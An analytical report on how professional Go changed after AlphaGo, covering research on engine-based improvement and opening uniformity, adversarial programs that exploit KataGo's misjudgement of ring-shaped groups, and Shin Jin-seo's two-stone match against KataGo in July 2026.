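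Tension was higher after 2016 than between 2000 and 2015, so modern professionals apparently leave more of the board unsettled. If they lose no more per move in these positions than their predecessors did in simpler ones, their middle game may have improved without any change in the gap. Cerioli and colleagues also found that professionals' error rates in balanced positions still rise steadily through the late middle game, while those of tournament engines stay low.

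Beginners' games have more tension than masters' games, and random moves produce more than either, so high tension alone isn't a sign of skill. Tension began to rise in 2008, which the researchers link to early Monte Carlo programs, but these were still far too weak to influence professionals. Something else must have started the trend, although engines may have strengthened it later.

### Memorisation and understanding

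Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals had merely memorised engine moves. In their best-known test, they removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 per cent of the total, and found a similar improvement after AlphaGo in the remaining moves.

This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that players copied KataGo's first choices and otherwise played as before. But a professional can memorise other engine moves. Leela Zero, Fine Art or an older version of KataGo may rank a different move first, and engines usually display several candidates. If a player has memorised a move that KataGo ranks second by a fraction of a point, the test counts it as the player's own good judgement.

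Removing the moves that match the engine's also changes which positions remain. Suppose professionals have learned the engine's move in a difficult position where they used to make mistakes. Their earlier mistakes stay in the sample, but their new correct moves drop out. The average quality of the remaining moves then rises even if the professionals play no better in any other position.

The researchers found that the quality of play also rose in moves 21 to 50, even though by move 21, 99 per cent of openings had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained. They argue that players can't have memorised the best move for a position they have never seen. This is true of the whole board, but players can still memorise sequences for a single corner. They can start the flying dagger in a new whole-board position and still follow a memorised sequence for dozens of moves.

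A more demanding test measured players' replies just after an opponent first departed from the engine's preferred line, where a memorised line would have ended. These replies improved too. Players can prepare for common departures, especially moves that humans have long favoured, but they can't prepare for all of them, so this test is the study's best evidence that professionals' judgement also improved.

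The rise in novelty might also have come from memorised engine games. The researchers tested this by generating 600,000 engine moves and adding them to the archive as if they had been played before AlphaGo, which hardly changed the results. But at 60 moves per game, those moves make up only 10,000 openings, far fewer than professionals can explore by entering their own variations.

Match rates offer some evidence of copying. Choi and colleagues found that after February 2017, the rate at which players chose Leela Zero's top move rose by 3.1 percentage points more among young players than among older ones. For the engine's top five moves, the difference was only 1.8 points. More than a third of the extra increase in top-move choices must therefore have come from young players switching to the top move from another of the top five. This switch could reflect either better judgement or memorisation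 of the engine's top moves.

Players also spend less time on standard patterns, which suggests recall, since remembering a sequence is quicker than working it out. Memory and understanding probably support each other. A player who knows the first ten moves of a joseki has more time for the position that follows, and knowing why the moves work makes them easier to remember.

DeepMind's experiment with chess grandmasters tested whether players had learned ideas or only moves, which game records alone can't show. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for patterns of activity inside AlphaZero's network that corresponded to ideas about how to play. They kept the ideas that were new compared with human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.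 They did better on the new puzzles, whose answers they could not have memorised. But there were only four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle.

### New moves and uniform openings

A common complaint about professional Go since AlphaGo is that opening sequences have converged across the profession, as described in AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*. This seems to contradict the rise in novelty, but Choi and colleagues' counts of corner patterns support it. The sum of the squares of all the patterns' shares, a standard measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05 shortly after engines became available, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

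Both findings can be true because the concentration figure describes single corners, while the Novelty Index requires a new sequence on the whole board. A game can therefore be new even if every corner follows a popular pattern. With only 20 patterns to choose from in each of four corners, players could still produce 160,000 combinations, more than the number of games in Beheim's collection. Varying the order in which they play the corners adds further possibilities.

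Openings can become more novel and more uniform at the same time, because novelty is measured against past games and uniformity against other games of the same period. When professionals took up the early 3-3 invasion, their games diverged sooner from earlier recorded games. As more of them played it, their openings also became more alike. Beheim's figures suggest a rapid change of fashion like this. The difference between one year's first two moves and the previous year's jumped in 2018, then returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. The third to fifth moves showed a similar jump.

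Factors other than engines have also made openings more similar. The variety of first moves had been falling for decades before AlphaGo, and it rose moderately when strong engines arrived. Beheim links the long decline to a change in who plays whom. Professionals used to form many small groups, but international tournaments and the internet joined them into a few large ones, so a good idea now reaches everyone quickly and displaces local alternatives.

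Professionals play very similar openings but still decide many later moves for themselves. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* reports that Shin Jin-seo chooses KataGo's recommended move 37.5 per cent of the time, more than any other professional. The average is about 28.5 per cent.

These percentages don't measure originality. Two professionals can depart from the engine in the same way, and many of the moves that match the engine's are forced. The figures also depend on the engine's version, the length of its search and the stage of the game. In the 2023 study, professionals since 1950 matched KataGo in about 40 per cent of their opening moves, but that doesn't mean they played more like an engine than Shin does.

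*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of 300 years of games in which people's agreement with an engine similar to AlphaGo Zero rose gradually, then steeply from 2017. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that people copied the engines' solutions and kept using them. The increase before 2017 must have come from human play alone, since there was no strong engine to copy.

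The strongest professionals have the most uniform openings. In 2021, the ten most common corner patterns made up 67 per cent of the corner patterns started by players in the top tenth of the rankings, compared with 53 per cent for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think that top players are better at working out why an unexplained move is good and how to continue after it. Top players may also have more time and help to prepare, and their opponents may be more likely to punish small inaccuracies. Lower-ranked players' moves nevertheless improved more, probably because these players had more mistakes to eliminate.

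## Weaknesses that people found in superhuman engines, 2022 to 2026

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that beats KataGo almost every time but loses to most amateurs. The studies of professional play treat a strong engine's evaluation as close to the truth, and for ordinary games there was little reason to doubt this, since professionals had stopped beating such engines without a handicap.

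### Training against a fixed opponent

An adversarial policy is a way of playing that wins by provoking one particular opponent into mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained theirs much as DeepMind had trained AlphaZero, but changed three things:

- The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves.
- When it looked ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
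- It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to a newer version, and later to one that searched more deeply.

In self-play, both sides have the same blind spots, so neither learns to exploit them. An opponent whose network doesn't change keeps repeating its mistakes, so a program trained against it becomes more likely to play the moves that lead to them. The program that attacked KataGo had a small network, with 6 blocks to KataGo's 40, and started from random weights. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but had no access to that network's weights.

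The researchers also tested the attacking program against people, to check whether it beat KataGo simply by being better at Go. One of them, a Go novice, beat it with both colours. They then put it on KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, the level of a beginner. So beginners can beat a program that beats KataGo, even though KataGo beats professionals.

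### Winning by passing

The first successful attack used a scoring rule. When two people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. KataGo was playing under a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer score the board without this agreement. This version removes dead stones only from areas that the owner could not lose even by passing on every turn. Other dead stones stay on the board, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player.

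The attacking program secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. A human would consider those stones dead, and KataGo in effect evaluated them the same way. After KataGo played its last stone, its network predicted that it would win by about 134 points on average. KataGo then passed, the attacking program passed too, and KataGo lost by an average of 86 points because the scattered stones kept most of its territory from counting.

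The program won 99.9 per cent of its games this way against KataGo playing without search. Its training took about 20 days of processor time, 0.13 per cent of what KataGo's took.

Some readers objected that KataGo had only behaved as a sensible human would. In a forum discussion, Tony Wang agreed that the attacking program won through a technicality, but replied that KataGo had trained under this rule. The researchers had also switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass early as a courtesy to human opponents. Still, this attack reveals little about KataGo's understanding of Go. The attack stopped working when KataGo ran 32 or more simulations per move, and a few lines of code that forbade early passing blocked it completely.

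### The ring

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against a version of KataGo with this fix, and the program found a different way to win. The training took far more computation than before, about 14 per cent of the amount used to train KataGo.

In a typical game, the program plays poor moves from the start, and KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20 the program begins a small group in one quarter of the board. The group looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that eventually connect to form a ring.

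From move 74 the program slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. The ring now has enemy stones on both sides and is running out of liberties. KataGo could save it by connecting it to other stones or by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties and cannot gain more. Even someone who has played for only a few months might see this. KataGo plays elsewhere until move 189, when it is too late, and the loss of the ring decides the game. In such games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

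More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the attacking program |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with 128 simulations per move. Ten million take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. With 500,000 simulations, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten still winnable positions that it had misplayed with 1,600. But the attacking program later learned to set traps that took longer to close, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect them. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

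### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wu, KataGo's author, suggested that the network misjudges ring-shaped groups because it counts their liberties more than once. The network works out how many liberties a connected group has by passing information from point to point through its filters. In a ring, the information can travel round to where it started. If the network can't detect that it has already counted these liberties, it counts them again, and it might then rate a ring with six liberties as safe as a group with twelve or eighteen.

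Wang and colleagues did not test this idea directly, but they found that the ring itself causes the error. They constructed pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with the ring closed in one and broken in the other. In the simplest pair, the change did not affect the score, the best next moves, or any group's liberties or safety. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently. A few filters in the network's 26th layer reacted strongly to whether the ring was closed, while earlier layers showed no comparable difference.

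### From the program to Pelrine

Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player who co-wrote the paper, studied the program's games and learned to use the method without a computer's help. He says the player first sets up the inner group and gets the engine to surround it, then surrounds the resulting ring, and finally secures the capture before the engine responds to the threat. Meanwhile, the player has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

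Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was run by someone outside the project and was then the strongest bot available on KGS. He also won when he gave it three, five and nine handicap stones. A professional who received nine stones would practically never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo itself when it used 100,000 simulations per move. In that game, he had placed the inner group by move 36. At move 95, he reached a position where completing the ring was KataGo's best move. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

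Pelrine beat Leela Zero in the same way. The attacking program did much worse against other engines, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It still predicted KataGo's replies, but these engines played differently. Pelrine could adapt because he understood the purpose of the moves. Other players have since used rings to beat several more engines. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists Sai, Golaxy and Fine Art among the vulnerable ones.

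Professionals had studied with these engines for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. No professional would have had a reason to try, because building a ring means giving up most of the board to a superhuman opponent in the hope that it will overlook something obvious. The program that found the weakness started from random moves, so its search was not limited to strategies that seemed sensible to people.

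### KataGo's repairs

Wu responded in December 2022 by adding ring positions to KataGo's training, as he had done with flying dagger positions. He chose them by hand from the attacking program's games and spent hours making pairs in which the same ring had different numbers of liberties. About 0.08 per cent of self-play games then started from such positions. Go players online found other kinds of ring, which Wu added, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

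By May 2023 the original attacking program no longer won any games against KataGo when KataGo used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the program further against the repaired network, and the retrained program won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 simulations. It still built rings, but often at the side of the board instead of in the corner.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues, including Pelrine, Wang and Gleave, trained a new attacker that won 65 per cent of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 simulations. Wu added positions from those games as well. By May 2024 this attacker's win rate had fallen to 3 per cent, but another attacker, which built larger, oblong rings, won 75 per cent of its games.

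The group also found the "gift attack", which does not involve rings. In it, KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones for no good reason, expecting to take one back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, so one of the opponent's dead groups becomes alive. The attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations, but far fewer when KataGo searched more. It lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network, which had trained on such positions.

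### Two other defences

Wu's repairs depended on people supplying positions. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process with nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained until it could beat the improved KataGo or had used up its allotted computation. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary strength.

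KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker it trained against, usually winning more than 95 per cent of games with a moderate search. But the ninth attacker, which KataGo never trained against, won 59 per cent of games against the final version at 4,096 simulations. Two attackers trained separately won 81 and 91 per cent at 512 simulations but only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096, so the training gave partial protection. It also weakened KataGo's play. The final version lost about two-thirds of its games against the 2022 version it had started from, although it was still far stronger than any human.

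If Wu's explanation is right, a network that doesn't rely on local filters might be immune. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play. With a very large search it played at about the level of top professionals, and it won two of three games against professionals. Even the original attacking program, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games against this one at 512 simulations. An attacker trained against the transformer won 78 per cent at 65,536 simulations. Local filters therefore can't be the whole explanation, although a much deeper transformer might do better.

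The table gives the best ring attack that the researchers report against each version:

| Version attacked | Attacker's wins at 4,096 simulations | At 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023, added positions | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023, more positions | 65% | 35% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more positions | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
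| Transformer | – | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, and some happened to find better rings than others, so the rise from 2023 to 2024 does not mean that KataGo became easier to beat. For instance, the 35 per cent comes from the attacker trained against the May 2024 network. The one trained specifically against the December 2023 network reached only 27 per cent at that level of search.

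No one knows whether KataGo's current networks still have the weakness. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing a larger type of network that month and added transformers in July 2026, and there seems to be no published attack on either. Every version that the researchers targeted with a new attack was vulnerable, so the current ones probably are too. But the current networks have had two more years of training, and the transformer in the 2024 tests was small and had never trained on ring positions.

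### A missing concept or an unfamiliar position

One interpretation is that engines lack a concept that people have. Someone who learns Go understands that stones in a ring are one group whose liberties count once, and can apply this to a ring of any shape. KataGo may have learned a method that gives the right answer for nearly every group in its own games but fails when the group forms a ring. If so, training on one kind of ring should not protect KataGo against others, and KataGo's evaluation should change when a ring closes, even if nothing important on the board has changed.

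The alternative explanation is that any player fails in positions it hasn't practiced. Rings rarely arise in self-play, so KataGo has had little chance to learn about them. If this explanation is right, KataGo should also make serious mistakes in rare positions without rings. Enough varied practice should fix the weakness, and each new attack should be harder to find than the last.

There is evidence for both explanations. The paired positions and the nine rounds of training favour a missing concept. To a person, the attackers' rings differ only in detail, and a player who can beat one would almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo had to learn each variety separately. On the other hand, the gift attack and the hanezeki in Inoue's problem of 1713 have nothing to do with rings, and KataGo improved at both after practising them. Lee Sedol's move 78 may have worked partly because AlphaGo had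 seen few similar positions. The difficulty of developing new attacks gives no clear answer. At high levels of search, the version trained in nine rounds was harder to attack than the undefended KataGo, but the attacker that beat the May 2024 network needed only about a quarter as much additional training as the previous attacker.

Lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, because people rarely see rings either, yet a beginner can count the liberties of the first one they meet. The two interpretations are compatible if KataGo's way of judging groups is wrong for rings and self-play produces too few rings to correct it. The revised version of *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) names self-play as a likely remaining cause. Self-play gives an engine little incentive to explore, because its opponent has the same strengths and faults, and the engine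 may settle on a method that works well enough against itself.

As the transformer trained, it became stronger but also more vulnerable to the original attack, as did a conventional network trained for comparison. An early, much weaker version of KataGo lost fewer games to some of the attacks than its successors did. Pelrine's analysis suggests that this version also failed to detect the traps, but it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

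A comparison with people also has to allow for the attackers having learned by playing huge numbers of games against an opponent that never changed. No professional would play that many games, and one who did would notice the trick after a few losses. Nobody knows what a program could find by practising against an unchanging copy of Shin Jin-seo. The copy might well have weaknesses, but they would probably not include mistakes that a beginner could correct.

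### Engines as judges of professional games

Engines' errors in judging rings cast little doubt on the finding that professionals' openings have improved. In the three main studies, that finding is based on the first 30 to 60 moves, and in the attackers' games the ring usually comes under threat much later. Professionals also don't give away most of the board to build one. An error this rare would hardly affect the studies' averages.

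The finding matters more for how researchers check an engine's judgement. They often repeat an analysis with a deeper search. Cerioli and colleagues did this for their measure of strategic tension, raising KataGo's search from 20 to 200 simulations. The results hardly changed, so random variation in the search probably didn't distort them. But the check can't rule out an error in the network itself, since some of KataGo's mistakes about rings persisted even after a billion simulations. The check also used KataGo's games against itself, where positions that the network misjudges are likely to be rarest.

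Both KataGo and Leela Zero misjudge rings, which is more evidence that separately trained engines can share a fault. But a shared fault could explain the professionals' improvement only if it occurred often in ordinary openings, and nobody has found one that does.

A player reviewing a single game has more reason for caution, because KataGo may give a 99 per cent win rate to the side that is about to lose when a large group forms a ring around enemy stones. The player can check the estimate by counting the liberties of the ring and of the stones inside it.

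## Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul, each with a two-stone handicap in his favor, and won two. Eight years earlier he had lost all five of his games against ELF OpenGo without a handicap. In January 2019, aged 18, he also lost to HanDol, the South Korean engine that Lee Sedol played later that year. Aju News quotes him as saying there had been "a big difference in judgment" and that his generation of professionals would find it difficult to win. By 2026 he had studied with engines for years and was the clear world number one, so the match tested how close such a player could come to the best engine professionals use.

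### The conditions

The match marked ten years since AlphaGo's games with Lee Sedol. Lee Ha-yeong (2026) reports in *'I'll Take Two Stones'* that someone had proposed a game between Shin and AlphaGo when Hassabis visited South Korea in April, but Google objected. Shin chose the two-stone handicap himself. He thought nobody could beat an engine on even terms any more, expected to be the favourite with three stones, and considered two worth trying.

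Shin had five hours per game, followed by a single 30-second countdown period, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. They would play all three games whatever the score. Shin received 50 million won per game and another 50 million for each win, for a total of 250 million won, plus a car for winning twice. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to *'Human Beats AI'* (Lee Geon, 2026), and a 1-dan professional placed its stones on the board. Press reports name the hardware but not the network. KataGo probably used an older network built from filters, because its developers released their first version with transformers eight days after the last game.

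Sources disagree about the komi in the final game. Kim Mi-jeong (2026) reports in *Shin Jin-seo Wins Two in a Row against 'KataGo'* that KataGo received 18.5 points, while Nate Morse, the Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed, says it received half a point. Morse's figure must be right, because a komi of 18.5 would have cancelled out the two stones and made the game about even at the start, but Lee Geon reports that the engine's estimate of Shin's chances never fell below 99 per cent. Kim may have mistaken the value of the handicap for the komi.

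### What two stones are worth

Komi offers a way to convert handicap stones into points. Let k be the komi that makes an ordinary game fair. Without komi, Black starts k points ahead because Black moves first. If Black passed, White would be k points ahead instead, so a pass costs 2k. A two-stone game begins as if Black had played, White had passed and Black had played again. Black therefore leads by k for moving first and by another 2k for White's pass, less the half-point komi:

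lead = 3k − 0.5

The lead is 19 points if k is 6.5, the usual komi in South Korea, and 17.5 if k is 6. Morse's estimate of 18 to 18.5 lies between the two. KataGo would almost never lose such a lead against itself, but Morse estimates that professionals lose it to Fine Art in about nine out of ten casual games.

### The first game: an unfamiliar opening

Shin resigned the first game, on 17 July, after 245 moves (Lee Bok-jin, 2026, *Ten Years after Lee Sedol*). At move 3 KataGo approached a corner from three spaces away on the fourth line, which is further than usual. Morse found the move so odd that he thought KataGo must be using a special setting for handicap games.

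Shin drew a similar conclusion in a later interview, according to Morse. He said he had expected moves designed to exploit him rather than KataGo's best moves, and he played too defensively. Later he felt he had to make up for this, so he entered the centre and started a fight, which he lost. Live in the Future instead describes an early counterattack, but also attributes the defeat to fighting. Shin told interviewers he regretted the quality of the game and hoped at least to reach an endgame in the next two games.

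### The second game: a memorised fight

Shin won the second game, on 19 July, by 4.5 points. It lasted 290 moves and about four hours and 50 minutes, as Cheon Byeong-hyeok reports in *'Humanity's Representative' Shin Jin-seo Overcomes AI with Two Stones* (2026). In the lower right corner the players played out the flying dagger, a long joseki that, unlike most, is hard for either side to leave unfinished.

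The sequence suited Shin, who had the lead. He lost about 14 points of his starting advantage in 145 moves, or roughly a tenth of a point per move. If he played 20 moves from memory without loss, he saved about two points compared with playing 20 average moves of his own. The sequence also settled a large part of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo would have done better with a slightly inferior variation that ended early and left more of the corner open.

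In its ordinary mode, KataGo searches for good moves against an opponent who evaluates positions as it does, and it does not estimate what a human would find difficult. Morse is therefore speaking figuratively in saying that KataGo expected the sequence to be too complicated for a human and had no idea that Shin could have memorised it. KataGo had also received extra training on the flying dagger since 2020, so both sides could be expected to play it well.

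Jeong Myeong-jin (2026) writes in *Ten Years after AlphaGo, AI and Humans Meet Again* that Shin had spent more than a month preparing his strategy for this game. Jeong does not mention the flying dagger, and any leading professional would already have known much of the sequence. But the line uses up space and Shin knew it by heart, so it fits such a strategy.

Morse was most impressed that Shin fought KataGo late in the middle game and still won. He thinks Shin read sequences more accurately than KataGo in all three games, and that the engine's advantage was in judging which of several outcomes was better. This is one strong amateur's impression, and the final scores don't measure the two skills separately.

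### The third game: territory

On 21 July KataGo began at the 3-4 point in the upper left, unlike in the first two games, and Shin took the 3-4 point in the lower right. Both then took territory without much fighting. Shin built a large area along the top and into the centre. According to Live in the Future, he launched a limited attack at move 80. He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves, in about three hours and 20 minutes.

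Kim reports that at the press conference Shin called this his most complete game, but said the second game had given him the greatest sense of achievement because he had come through a difficult position.

### "My own Go"

Shin said after the match that he had played his own Go rather than imitate AI (Edaily, *'I Played My Own Go Rather Than Imitate AI'*, 2026). Live in the Future quotes him more fully as saying that simply copying engine moves had led to heavy fighting and "frequent, easy losses". He lost only one game in the match, so he was probably referring to practice games as well.

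His "own Go" was not his normal style, however. According to Kim, he said it had been hard to set that style aside and play defensively. He also still used what he had learned from engines. Morse says he had memorised KataGo's own answers in the flying dagger. But he stopped choosing an engine's recommended moves regardless of whether he could handle what came next.

Suppose Shin is 15 points ahead and KataGo's first choice keeps the whole lead but starts a fight, while a quieter move gives up one point and avoids the fight. KataGo's choice is better if he plays the fight perfectly. But if he has a one-in-ten chance of making a mistake that loses 20 points, he loses two points on average by fighting, so the quiet move is better. It is also safer, because he would still be ahead after losing one point but not after losing 20.

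Live in the Future goes too far in saying that Shin won by abandoning the engine's approach entirely. Part of its evidence is that he matches KataGo's moves more often than other professionals do, but it gives no match rate for these three games. It also describes his loss in the first game both as a return to instinct and as the result of playing the way KataGo had taught him.

### How much of the lead Shin kept

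The table assumes a starting lead of 18.5 points, the upper end of Morse's estimate. The last column shows the average number of points lost per move Shin made.

| Game | Result | Lead kept | Points lost | Loss per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | none | more than 18.5 | more than 0.15 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 | 24% | 14 | 0.10 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 | 62% | 7 | 0.06 |

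These are net losses. If Shin lost ten points in the third game and KataGo lost three, the result would be the same as if he had lost seven and KataGo none.

Morse doesn't believe that Shin could have kept an even game close if he had played Black without komi, although the last result seems to suggest it by Morse's own calculation, since seven points is about the value of the first move. A player with a large lead can give up points for safety, as in the example above, and without the lead Shin would have had to enter fights he was able to avoid. But he probably chose to give up some of the points he lost, and in that respect the table understates his strength.

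Live in the Future takes the falling losses as a sign that the gap between Shin and KataGo depends on how he plays. Shin's explanation supports this, but three results can also differ by chance, and the three games differed from the opening onward.

### How KataGo plays from behind

Shin thought KataGo's perfection was a weakness, because it doesn't gamble even when it is losing. A human giving a handicap usually sets traps, which may lose points if the opponent sees through them. Suppose a trap loses White two points if Black answers correctly and gains 15 if Black doesn't. Against someone who errs one time in five, it gains 0.2 × 15 − 0.8 × 2 = 1.4 points on average. KataGo's search evaluates the trap as if Black will answer the way KataGo would, so it counts the trap as a two-point loss and plays something else.

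KataGo at least keeps reducing the deficit where it can, because its search counts points as well as wins. It also has the handicap setting that Morse suspected was in use in the first game. In training for this setting, one copy of KataGo searches more deeply than its opponent and learns which aggressive moves work against a player who reads less far ahead.

Morse says the organisers turned some of these features down for the match. KataGo also didn't calculate during Shin's turns, although he often thought for much longer than 20 seconds. The match therefore shows what Shin could do against KataGo under settings fairly favourable to him. A version that set traps might have beaten him at the same two-stone handicap.

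### The time advantage

Shin used much more time than KataGo. KataGo made about 145 moves in the second game, so it used at most 48 minutes, which left at least four hours of the game's total for Shin. He averaged at least about 100 seconds per move and could spend far longer on difficult ones. Both his wins took less than five hours, so he did not have to play under the 30-second countdown in either.

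More time would have helped KataGo too, but probably not much. KataGo is already superhuman at 128 simulations, while a good home computer can run up to about 55,000 in 20 seconds, and the match machine had four graphics cards. Extra thinking time is also not enough for a human to win an even game, as ELF OpenGo showed by winning 20 games against professionals who had no time limit. Go Magic's course *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes the stones and the extra time as a combined handicap, meant to give each side a roughly equal chance.

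### Earlier handicap games

Lee Ha-yeong, writing before the match, called it the first in which the strongest human would receive a two-stone handicap against an engine. Leading professionals had played engines with that handicap before. Ke Jie received two stones against Fine Art in January 2018 and lost. Lee Sedol received two stones in the first and third games of his farewell match against HanDol in December 2019. He won the first after the engine misread a fight, but lost the third. He gave HanDol a komi of 7.5 in those games, which reduced his advantage to about 11 or 12 points.

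Shin did better than either of them, against an engine that was probably stronger. This suggests that the best human has improved relative to engines, but the comparison rests on a handful of games with different engines, time limits and komi. The casual games against Fine Art are a larger sample. Professionals who win them usually do so by half a point to 3.5 points, according to Morse, who had never heard of anyone winning by 11.5. But those players had only a minute per move and no prize to prepare for.

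### Three games and many headlines

If Shin had only the one-in-ten chance that Morse gives an average professional against Fine Art, he would win at least two games out of three about 3 per cent of the time. His chance of winning a game under the match conditions was therefore probably higher, but three games are too few to estimate it precisely. By a standard calculation, two wins in three games are consistent with any chance between 9 and 99 per cent. This assumes that his chance stayed the same throughout the match, although he changed his approach after the first game.

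Some headlines left out the handicap. Seoul Shinmun's *Shin Jin-seo First in Humanity to Break the Wall of AI KataGo* (2026) mentions it only in the summary, and Kang Seong-jeon's report for ETNews, *'Ten Years after the AlphaGo Shock'* (2026), describes Shin as surpassing AI. Cheon was more careful, adding "albeit" with two stones. Lee Geon also makes a more precise claim, that Shin is the first professional to win two official two-stone games in a row against KataGo since engines became much stronger. Kim recalls that many in the Go world would have considered even one win meaningful.

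Shin almost certainly did not exploit KataGo's error in judging ring-shaped groups. In that attack, KataGo's estimate shows it winning almost to the end, but in the third game the estimate favoured Shin from start to finish, and he held more territory. Accounts of the second game describe nothing resembling a ring. Shin took advantage of KataGo's predictability, but he did so with sound moves.

The sponsors plan to repeat the match next year. Morse, who heard about their plans at the US Go Congress, says they may keep the two stones but turn on KataGo's handicap setting and let it calculate during its opponent's turns. If the human player won again, a later match might have no handicap stones and no komi, which would reduce the starting lead to about seven points. Shin told Edaily that he would like to start from a less favourable position next time.
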